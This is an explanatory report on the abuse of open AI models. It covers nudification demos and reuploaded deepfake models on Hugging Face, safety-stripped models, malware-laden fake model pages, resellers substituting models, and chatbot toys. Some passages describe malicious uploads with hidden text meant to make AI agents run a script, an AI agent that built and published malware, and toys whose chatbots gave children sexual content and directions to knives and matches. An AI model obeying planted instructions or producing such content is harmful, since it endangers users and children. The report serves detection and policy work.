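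Bouchaud and Semenzin seem too confident in calling the 73% a lower bound because other Spaces openly invite sexual requests. Their own Spaces never worked, so a frustrated user could have sent several differently worded requests, each counted separately. The researchers deliberately recorded no accounts or addresses, so they cannot say how many people sent the 1,081 requests. People whom mainstream services have turned away may also be especially likely to try an unknown demo. The share on other Spaces could be higher or lower, but hundreds of sexual requests in one week to unpromoted demos are enough to show real demand.

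The figure for children is also not fully settled. A follow-up paper, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), puts it at up to 4.5% of cases, compared with the earlier 6.7%. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.) Most of the difference is probably because the follow-up counts all requests rather than only the sexual ones, but 6.7% of the sexual requests would still be about 4.9% of the total. On either figure, around 50 requests in a week involved a child.

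### The company's reply and a prototype test

On 30 July, two days after the audit came out, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Delangue. In the letter, which is on the website of the U.S. Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), she relayed what Hugging Face had told the magazine *Wired*. The company had acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It had also said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

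Hassan asked what review a Space goes through before it becomes public, how many Spaces the company had identified as able to make such images, and how many it had removed. She also asked which technical limits ruled out filtering, and how someone depicted in an image can notify the company. The deadline for a reply was 20 August, and Hugging Face does not appear to have published one.

European officials also responded to the audit, which came out six weeks after the European Parliament approved a ban on nudification apps. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content. The Commission said it was examining the findings, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over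 alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

In August, AI Forensics responded to the claim of technical impossibility by building a test. Its program sends a picture of a person to image-editing Spaces, then checks whether the result contains sexual content and whether the face still matches the original. The face match matters because an explicit image that shows no real person in particular does not depict anyone without their consent. The program must be able to operate each Space automatically, which is usually possible through a common framework used by 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces. Bouchaud and Faddoul report that the program found multiple Spaces that could undress an arbitrary person.

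The company was talking about filtering every request on the platform, so this doesn't quite refute it. The prototype instead tests each demo from outside, as an inspector might test a product bought in a shop. Occasional tests would still achieve much of the same goal, without anyone reading users' requests. But an owner can change a Space after it passes, so Hugging Face would have to repeat the tests.

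The note does not include how many Spaces the program tested or how often it was wrong. Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that their threshold for a matching face is arbitrary and that nudity detectors miss some of the abuse, as some users in their experiment asked for sexualized pictures of clothed women. The test also misses tools that generate a celebrity from a name alone, although 96% of the relevant requests were for pictures of people who are not public figures.

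### How 5,000 banned models came back

Payment companies can force a site to act when its own rules have not. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, because payment processors did not want to be associated with the sexual images people made with these models. Most of the models are small add-on files that teach an image generator to reproduce one person's face. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich.

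Civitai gave uploaders some time before the removals, and users used it to copy files. Two months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that over 5,000 of the models were now on Hugging Face. The uploaders had given the copies generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity returned nothing, but a separate website matched the old names to the new pages. The reporter found the copies by checking the Zurich researchers' list of deleted models against that website.

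About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face where a reporter could find them. The ban may have reduced the supply, though the rest could be on other sites or private disks.

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media. When a second outlet asked, a spokesperson said the team was "always working on identifying content" that broke its guidelines and invited the reporters to send what they had found. They did, and Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported in July 2025 that the company had removed some of the models but not all, and that the prolific uploaders had kept their accounts.

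Most of these users still had accounts a year later, though some or all of their files were gone. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, from June 2026, describes another user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nude pictures of people in and around politics, including members of Congress. If Hugging Face removes reported files but leaves the accounts open, someone has to keep checking for more.

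Hugging Face offers both free and paid accounts, according to *Hugging Face* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Payment companies could perhaps have put the same pressure on it, but there is no sign that they tried. People used Civitai mainly for pornography, so payment companies could easily see the risk to their reputations. The risk was less obvious on Hugging Face, where 5,000 files with dull titles were a tiny part of a catalogue that universities and large companies use every day.

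### One cyberattack model removed, others left up

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model with strong hacking skills. The stripped version's title advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same maker still had another stripped GLM-5.3 on the site (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). Its title did not mention attacks, and users had to accept conditions before downloading the files. The maker claimed that this model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

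That difference makes some sense if the company judges models by their declared purpose, but that standard doesn't explain why other uploaders' models stayed up while openly advertising offensive hacking. One model's makers claimed to have tested it, also a GLM-5.3 derivative, by having it produce working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one such model and left the rest. It may have acted on a report about that model alone, but this is a guess.

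An uploader can also easily satisfy a rule about declared purpose by changing the model's description. The two models from the same maker may behave differently, but a stripped GLM-5.3 can help with an attack whatever its title.

The specialists Stokel-Walker interviewed were divided over a broader rule. The developer of a tool for removing refusals said that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusal works inside a model, felt "a bit torn". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could strip a model themselves but thought that offering one to everybody was a different matter. Woodward's distinction is a good one, because taking down a public copy won't stop a skilled group but does add a step for people who would only use a model they could download ready-made.

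### Four ways to find an altered model

A hub could search for stripped models in four main ways instead of waiting for reports. Hugging Face also scans files for malware, but this would not help find stripped models, because they need not contain harmful code.

| Method | What the hub examines | What it finds best | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Names, tags and descriptions | Openly labelled models | A bland or misleading description |
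| File fingerprint | The exact contents of a file | Unaltered copies of a known file | Any change to the file |
| Family relations | Links between a model and its parents | Copies and descendants of a known model | Missing or false information about the parent |
| Behavioural test | Answers to test requests | Models that comply, whatever their label | A model that behaves well only on the test |

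Keyword searches take little effort, and most research on the subject depends on something like them. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, for example, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied thousands of image models on Hugging Face and Civitai through their metadata, the descriptive information attached to each file. Such searches work as long as uploaders want strangers to find their models. The people who moved the Civitai collection had their own index, so they didn't need descriptions. A site that began deleting models by keyword would encourage other uploaders to omit descriptions too, which would make the trade harder for researchers to measure.

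A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same code, and changing a single character produces a different one. Civitai used fingerprints to identify its models, and the Zurich researchers' list included them. With that list, Hugging Face could have found every unaltered copy, even under a new name, with practically no false alarms. The method is much less useful for stripped language models, because compressing a model produces a new file with a new fingerprint. Each distinct compressed copy would need its own entry, and someone would have to identify the file as stripped before adding it.

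Family relations can connect those copies. If Hugging Face knows that a model is stripped, it can trace the compressed versions and merges that other people made from it. Lin and colleagues' map of models used such relations, along with descriptions, and was far more accurate than keywords. But uploaders declare most of these links themselves, and one who wants to hide a model's origin can leave out the parent. Ancestry alone is also poor evidence of wrongdoing, since a harmless legal or medical adaptation may come from the same official release as a stripped model.

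A behavioural test comes closest to measuring how a model behaves, which is what people care about. It is also the most expensive, because the hub has to load and run each model, and the largest ones need several powerful processors. The results don't clearly separate stripped models from official releases, because some official releases rarely refuse requests and some stripped models often do. The hub would have to decide whether to ban only models whose safeguards were removed or all models that lack them. The second rule would also require it to take down a number of official releases.

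Testing whether an image model produces child abuse images by having it generate some could itself be a crime. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes having a program look inside the model for signs that someone trained it on such material, which doesn't require generating a picture. The proposal combines several kinds of analysis, and the paper leaves the controlled experiments to future work.

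### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate test gives many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 0.38% of the models on the hub are stripped, which is roughly what the originals and compressed copies in 10a Labs' census would amount to among slightly more than three million models. Suppose also that a test catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of all other models. Among a million models:

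Stripped models: 1,000,000 × 0.38% = 3,800

Correct flags: 3,800 × 95% = 3,610

Wrong flags: 996,200 × 1% = 9,962

Share of flags that are correct: 3,610 ÷ (3,610 + 9,962) ≈ 27%

Nearly three out of four flagged models would be legitimate. If the hub deleted every flagged model, it would remove almost 30,000 legitimate ones from a catalogue of three million. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one legitimate model in 2,500.

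A hub could still use the test if people checked the flags. Three million models would produce about 40,700 flags. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 6,800 hours, or a year's work for about four people. New uploads would add to the work, and difficult cases may take longer than ten minutes. Still, the cost looks manageable for a company that Nvidia values at $12.9 billion.

Narrowing the search first would help even more. GPT-5 classified about 70% of the candidates from 10a Labs' keyword search as relevant. If that classification was right, and the same test were applied only to those candidates, more than 99% of its flags would be correct. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because the unstripped models in this group, such as those for role-play, are the ones the test is most likely to flag by mistake. Narrowing the search this way would also miss every stripped model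 without a telltale description.

Rarity is much less of a problem for image-editing Spaces. If seven in nine can undress a person in a photograph, as in AI Forensics' small sample, nearly every flag would be correct. Even if only one in ten could, about 91% of flags would be correct at the same error rates. Hugging Face could start with the demos that run on its own processors, because closing one of those Spaces stops the service for all its users.

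## Models published or sold under another developer's name

Some people put a well-known name on something the named developer never made, or charge for one model and deliver another. These cases are much closer to ordinary counterfeiting than most stripped models are, because they deceive the downloader or customer. Most makers of stripped models say openly what they have done, so downloaders get the model described.

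### A fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text. In early May, a second page on Hugging Face seemed to offer the same model. The security firm HiddenLayer examined that page on 7 May and found that it delivered password-stealing software (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026).

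The page looked convincing because it had the same model name as the original and its account was called "Open-OSS", which resembles the name of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI's real account is "openai". The page's creator had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to the genuine model card. The page also topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

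The description matched OpenAI's except that it told visitors to run an included program. On Windows, that program secretly downloaded software that collected saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run it to wipe the machine and change every password stored there. Stolen cookies can let a thief into an account even if the owner uses a second login step.

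Hugging Face removed the page after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories, uploaded under another account on 24 April, that contained a nearly identical program. Several used the names of Qwen and DeepSeek models, and one was advertised as uncensored.

The Privacy Filter page was falsified under the World Health Organization's definition, because it misrepresented its source and contents. It is less clear whether the page was a counterfeit under trademark law, because the account name imitated OpenAI's but did not copy it exactly.

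### Why popularity figures prove so little

HiddenLayer considers the page's figures almost certainly inflated. The evidence is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and digits, and only ten fitted neither pattern.

The evidence on downloads is less direct, but the fake page's rate is hard to believe. Its figure works out to more than 13,500 downloads an hour. People were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, or a little over 4,000 times an hour.

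The download count is also easy to inflate. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for certain files counts as a download. By default this is a small settings file, so software can raise the count without downloading the model. Hugging Face also does not correct the figures for repeat requests by the same user, according to its *Publisher Analytics*.

Innocent activity distorts download totals too. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open language models, notes that bots, automated software tests and repeated requests inflate the figures, particularly for small models. When a company downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers, the figures understate its use. The report still found that downloads correlated strongly with all the other usage data it had. Download counts are therefore reasonable for comparing large model families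 over months, but they are a poor way to judge a page that is a day old.

Even famous models have unstable download totals. In June 2026, a Hugging Face forum user noticed that the all-time download count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro had dropped from 6.7 million to 6.0 million in five days. A staff member called this a known issue in the thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026).

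Fake endorsements are an old problem on sites where programmers share their work. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identified 18,617 repositories with fake star campaigns, involving about 301,000 accounts. Hugging Face's policy, as archived by ConductAtlas, bans offering people rewards for likes. The ban gives staff grounds to act, but it doesn't help visitors tell whether the likes on a page are real.

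A detailed, professional-looking description is also weak evidence of authenticity. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found that the length of the documentation and the number of code examples were among the best predictors of popularity. Most of the popular descriptions read by hand for the study also linked to a paper or to code. Anyone can reproduce all of these features by copying an official page.

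The account name is a better clue, though not a perfect one. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, warns that when a developer deletes its Hugging Face account, someone else can register the name. Programs that still use the old address would then download the new owner's files.

### Fake versions of stripped models

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, all offering uncensored models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the site Malspark, traces them to two accounts and reports 2,428 downloads by 27 November.

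One model accounted for 1,488 of those downloads, or 61%, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Its title included the name of a known producer of stripped models, who had nothing to do with it. The people who downloaded it knew they were getting an unofficial model, but this one was a counterfeit of that producer's work. The same account had created 12 empty pages named after models that people expected developers to release, perhaps to catch early searches for them.

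This model and another from the same account contained a hidden Windows program. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German account of the case, reports that the program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. It also targeted two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and used idle computers to mine cryptocurrency for its operator. The other account's three models were designed to make AI agents download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

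Düzgün's headline describes the downloads as "2400+ victims", but Düzgün notes in the article that downloads are not people. Loading one of the models was also harmless by itself. The hidden program started only if the user took a further step, and the script worked only if an agent obeyed it and had permission to run commands. Nobody knows how many computers were infected. Download counts can make an attack look bigger than it was, just as they can make a fake look popular.

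Hugging Face disabled all five repositories within days. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,807 by then. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the files still available on Ollama, where the page showed 173 downloads. Its fingerprint matched that of the malicious file, so Ollama could have found it if the two hubs shared a list of fingerprints from Hugging Face. Stripped models also get into apps more often through Ollama than through Hugging Face.

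Five repositories are few compared with the roughly 12,000 stripped models and compressed copies in 10a Labs' census. The real number of malicious uploads over time must be higher, because the scan covered a single day, long after the Privacy Filter copy was removed. A scan also finds only the kinds of tampering it was designed to detect.

Making such fakes may also be getting easier. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from 24 November, found by the security firm JFrog, in which an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole login details. The agent tested its work on itself and posted its operator's keys online. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no sign of an outside victim.

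### What malware scanning catches

Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time an owner changes a repository, and warns visitors if it finds something unsafe, according to the company's *Malware Scanning*. Cisco announced that it would also provide scanning for every public file on the site. Plushcap's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* describes continuous checks of more than 2.2 million repositories against VirusTotal's malware database.

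Even so, antivirus programs did not flag the five models when Düzgün tested the live files. File size may be part of the reason. KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, reports that the site's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, which seems to conflict with the promise to scan every file. The most downloaded of the five models has nine billion weights, which take up nearly 5 gigabytes at 4.25 bits each. The three models aimed at AI agents posed a different problem. They contained hidden instructions in ordinary text, and virus scanners look mainly for harmful programs.

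Developers often use models that scanners have flagged. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracked 16,977 flagged models on Hugging Face and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in the code of at least one public project. More than 1,200 hosted demos used a flagged model. The paper also analysed code from 817 repositories in detail and found no evidence that developers checked where a model came from.

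Developers may have some reason to ignore the flags. A flag can mean only that a file's format allows code to run when someone opens it, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that code inside a model is not always malicious. One flagged model in the study, a tool for classifying the mood of a text, has over 655,000 downloads. If popular, apparently ordinary models carry the same sort of warning as a dangerous one, people are likely to take the warning less seriously.

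### Resellers that may serve a different model

Someone who pays for a commercial model usually gets access through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, rather than a model file. The customer's software sends requests to a server and gets answers back. Several AI companies don't sell access in China, Russia and some other countries, and resellers have begun selling it there. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that sell access to commercial models using their own credentials, bypass regional restrictions and do not disclose where they send the requests.

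The researchers first searched the code published with papers from two 2024 AI conferences for the addresses of such services. They then searched GitHub for other projects using the same addresses, and repeated this until they found no new ones. They identified 17 services, used in 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

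Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular services. They sent each one a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. This method is also called fingerprinting, but it gives only a probable match, unlike a file fingerprint. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was a different model from the one the service claimed to sell. In three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers still differed from that model's unusually strongly.

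| Model the customer paid for | Closest match | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason at length | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
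| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Another version of DeepSeek's model | 1 |

Only the six cases in the first four rows look like the familiar fraud of selling a cheap product under the name of an expensive one. It is less obvious why a reseller would supply a larger or newer model than the customer ordered, although one of these resellers charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

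The researchers checked their method on six test services whose models they knew. It wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time, which would produce fewer than one false positive in 24, so chance cannot explain most of the mismatches. The check included one pair of closely related models from the table, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It did not include GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 or GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, so those two mismatches are less certain. The figure for substitution by a weaker model is six in 24, not 11. Neither figure applies to the 14 services the researchers did not test.

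Some resellers apparently supplied the right model but got much worse results from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though the resellers' answers to the fingerprinting questions matched that model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasons before it answers, to save money. The drops in accuracy are so similar that they may have a common cause, such as a shared supplier.

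Harmfulness scores were sometimes lower at resellers than on the official service and sometimes higher. With one method of getting round refusals, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on the official service and about 0.67 at the resellers. With another method, GPT-5-mini's score was only slightly higher at one reseller, at 0.04 compared with 0.02 on the official service. Customers who buy from a reseller don't reliably get a less safe model, but researchers who test safety through one may publish results about a model that nobody can identify.

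The researchers found no relationship between a reseller's price and the loss of accuracy, though with only 24 cases they could have missed a moderate one.

### Checks on companies that host open-weight models

Anyone may host an open-weight model and sell access to it if the licence allows, so these sellers are usually legitimate and the doubt is about quality. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found that its K2 model performed differently from one host to another and that customers had no easy way to check. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes the test the company published in response, which concentrates on tool calls, the instructions by which a model operates other software. The test sends the host a standard set of requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*).

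Moonshot released a broader set of tests with a later model, Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six tests. One checks that the host enforces the settings Moonshot requires, such as how much randomness the model uses. Four others cover reading text in images, interpreting pictures, tool calls and programming. The sixth, a set of long mathematical problems, can expose damage from compression that shorter tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also plans a public ranking of hosts and gives them early access to new models so that they can fix faults before customers use the models.

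Many of the faults were honest mistakes. Moonshot AI traced a significant portion of the odd results users reported to incorrect settings. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer used the K2 test to investigate tool-calling problems with vLLM, a program for running models on servers. The developer recommended versions of Kimi K2 with corrected supporting files. In the World Health Organization's terms, a badly configured Kimi is substandard, while a small Qwen model sold as GPT-4o-mini is falsified.

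Classing a model as substandard requires a specification, which most models lack. Moonshot's published scores supply much of one for Kimi. One weakness is that Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is grading its competitors against its own service. Another is that none of the six tests measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. A host could serve a derivative of Kimi stripped of its safeguards and pass them all, if the stripping had not damaged the model's other abilities.

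### What each victim could have checked

| Victim | Most useful check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone looking for Privacy Filter | Follow the link from OpenAI's own website | A hijacked official account |
| Someone looking for a known producer's stripped model | Compare the account with the producer's usual one | Anything harmful that the real producer added |
| A reseller's customer | Find out who runs the service, then fingerprint the model | A switch to another model after the test |
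| A customer of a company hosting Kimi | Run the developer's test | Missing refusals |

People who wanted Privacy Filter had the easiest check, since they needed only about a minute to look at the account name. Software that automatically verified a digital signature would have exposed the impostor even if they missed the name.

People who want stripped models are in a weaker position because they have no official website to start from. Even if they find the right account, they have to trust a producer who is often anonymous. KIberblick recommends looking at how long the account has been active and whether its owner explains how the file was made, and warns against relying on downloads or likes. Checking a file's fingerprint helps only if the first copy was safe. The account that uploaded the two infected models changed them several days later, so anyone who had approved the first version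 would have needed to check again.

A reseller's customers have no model file to inspect, so they must test what they receive, as a manufacturer does when it suspects that chips it bought were relabelled. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking at least 24 fingerprinting questions, comparing the answers statistically with the official model's, and repeating a benchmark in at least three sessions. They also suggest repeating a few of the questions every day, since a reseller can change models at any time. The easiest check they suggest is looking up the company's registration. Only one of the 17 services had a valid registration.

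Some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges beside their prices, but customers cannot confirm the claim. Independent websites have also begun testing resellers, and these tests should be more useful as long as resellers cannot recognise the test requests and send only those to the genuine model.

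## A chatbot repackaged as a children's toy

The Kumma teddy bear, sold for $99 by the Singapore company FoloToy, let children talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o over the internet by holding down a button in its paw. Buyers apparently got the model FoloToy advertised, unlike many of the resellers' customers, and nobody had stripped the model's safeguards. But FoloToy had put a chatbot made for teenagers and adults into a soft toy, and no law required anyone to test how it would talk to a small child.

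### What the 2025 tests found

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, publishes a report on dangerous toys every year. The 40th, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, came out in November and was the first to cover chatbot toys. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four of them, but one, Robot MINI, could not stay online long enough for a proper test. They asked the other three where to find dangerous household objects, then brought up sex, drugs and violence, first briefly and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

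| Toy | Price and advertised ages | Dangerous objects it helped to locate | Mature subjects in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket (unrelated to xAI's model) | $99, ages 3 to 12 | Plastic bags | Kept to clear limits |
| Miko 3, a small robot with a screen | $199, ages 5 to 10 | Plastic bags, matches | Could not hold a long conversation |
| Kumma | $99, no age given | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Sexually explicit |

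In short exchanges all three usually avoided mature subjects, though Kumma tended to give some information before changing the topic. It did much worse in long conversations. When a researcher mentioned "kink" in one that had started with a children's cartoon, Kumma explained the idea, listed several kinds and asked about the user's preferences. In others it described sexual practices in detail and brought up ones the researcher had not mentioned.

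The testers were adults, and some questioned the toy persistently. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. They published a sample of answers rather than a count, and the toys answered the same question differently on different occasions. The tests therefore show that Kumma could produce this material, but not how often a child would hear it. The answers about household objects are more worrying, because a five-year-old might well ask where the matches are.

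The bad answers came from more than one company's models. Kumma's owners could choose between models on a website. The bear's step-by-step account of lighting a match came from Mistral Large, by the French developer Mistral, and the sexual conversations came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Why the long conversations went wrong

OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. A chatbot processes the earlier conversation each time it produces an answer, so one questionable answer makes another more likely. A user can also approach a subject gradually, without asking any question that looks very different from the last.

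Miko 3 mostly avoided this because it retained almost nothing between questions, so the conversation couldn't drift. When a researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue and asked it to name the colour a moment later, it couldn't answer. The lack of memory also made it a dull companion.

Forgetting isn't the only solution. Curio's rocket held long conversations and still refused to discuss weapons, even in a game about Norse warriors. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, so the rocket probably ran at least partly on OpenAI's technology too. If it did, the rocket and the bear differed largely because of what each toymaker had added to the model.

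### Made for one audience, sold to another

Much of what Kumma got wrong, such as saying that knives are usually in a kitchen drawer, would have been ordinary help on an adult's phone. GPT-4o's developer had trained and tested the model for users who could be trusted with that answer, not for children playing with a teddy bear.

Of the World Health Organization's classes, "unregistered" fits Kumma most closely, because no regulator had evaluated its chatbot for children. Kumma was not falsified, since FoloToy named the model openly, or substandard, since there was no specification for how a toy should talk. As physical products, American toys have to meet more than 100 tests and standards, and independent laboratories check them for hazards such as lead. In December 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that there were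 still no comparable rules to keep children away from chatbots that discuss inappropriate subjects.

OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet it allowed toymakers to build them into products for much younger children, provided they followed usage policies that require developers to "keep minors safe". It also offered toymakers tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not establish whether they had to use them. It may be reasonable to leave the details to toymakers, who know what the product is and who will play with it, but somebody then has to check that they have done the work. In FoloToy's case, PIRG seems to have been the first outsider to do so.

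### Eleven days later

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report. FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company had withdrawn Kumma and all its other AI toys, according to CP24 (2025). On 24 November, 11 days after PIRG published its findings, FoloToy announced that it was resuming sales.

FoloToy itself decided the conditions for its return. It says it carried out an internal safety audit, strengthened content moderation and introduced new safety rules, which it sent out through its cloud system. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

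It was unclear which model the bear now used. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the choices on Kumma's website. Gizmodo found a statement on FoloToy's site saying that its toys ran on GPT-4o, while AFP, also citing the site, reported that Kumma had moved to Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. All three may have been right at some point that week, since owners can switch models and companies forget to update their web pages. Parents who had read about the suspension still had no good way to find out which model the bear used.

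Whichever model the bear used, the changes seem to have worked. When PIRG tested it again in December 2025, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. A year later it cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy could make these changes without anyone returning a bear because the answers came from servers.

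It is hard to say how much credit OpenAI deserves, because the suspension, the withdrawal and a lot of bad publicity all came within about a week. The Smart AI Bunny, made by Alilo, offers a rough comparison. It also gave sexually explicit answers in PIRG's 2025 tests, and Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review". OpenAI was still checking whether the bunny used its service. In 2026 the bunny failed again. Publicity alone evidently did not fix it, which is some reason to think that losing a supplier pushes a toymaker to fix its product, but two toys are very thin evidence.

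### More toys, similar failures

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. Daily Voice reports that the filters on two of them, Alilo's bunny and the $120 GoLabs AI Panda, became less reliable as conversations went on. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Alilo markets the bunny for children as young as three and charges $4.99 a month for its chatbot. Tangermann reports that NBC News, in its own tests, easily got the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat, to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail.

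Like the 2025 tests, these trials covered only a few products, not the whole market. They do show that a toymaker can build a chatbot toy that stays within its limits, and that a shopper can't identify it from the listing. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while giving its age range as 16 to 18.

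Removing listings one at a time had not worked well. Amazon took down one plush bunny after a British group, Alliance 4 Children, reported a disturbing conversation about consent and touching. According to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), the bunny was back under another seller after 48 hours, and Amazon removed it again.

By early December, Amazon had removed most chatbot toys aimed at children and was requiring brands to get approval before selling one. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that eBay had not done the same and that Amazon still sold AI companions for adults. That exception will be hard to police if sellers can keep a toy on the site by calling it a product for adults.

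### Bans in California and New York

Two American states have gone further and banned these toys for a time.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Length of ban | Four years | Five years |
| Toys covered | Certain chatbot toys for children under 16 | Certain chatbot toys for children 12 and under |
| In force from | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |

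Both laws ban manufacture as well as sale. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). Giella also mentions a Pennsylvania bill for a three-year ban.

A ban treats the repaired Kumma and the unrepaired bunny alike. That seems unfair if the only problem is what the toys say, since a laboratory could test each one through long conversations, much as PIRG did. The bans make more sense as a response to a second worry, about what happens to young children who grow attached to a machine. When a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if the researcher left, it answered that it would be very sad, and Kumma introduced itself as the user's best AI friend. Nobody has long-term evidence on the effects of such attachment, and testing the toys' conversations wouldn't provide any. *‘Dangerous,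 Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, advises against AI toys for children under five and urges "extreme caution" from 6 to 13.

There is a case against the ban. Murray and colleagues cite research in which a chatbot helped primary school pupils learn English, although they note that researchers want systems built for teaching, not the general-purpose chatbots inside today's toys. The California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California opposed the state's bill, according to the California State Assembly. The bill's sponsor, Steve Padilla, called the ban a "pause button" that gives the state time to get the protections right. Four years is long enough to write a test for chatbot toys, but the ban will achieve much less if nobody writes one.

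### When nobody can cut off the model

OpenAI could act quickly against FoloToy because GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers. When a developer closes a toymaker's account, every toy that uses that account loses the model at once, including those already sold. In an ordinary recall, the company has to reach each owner and persuade them to give up the toy.

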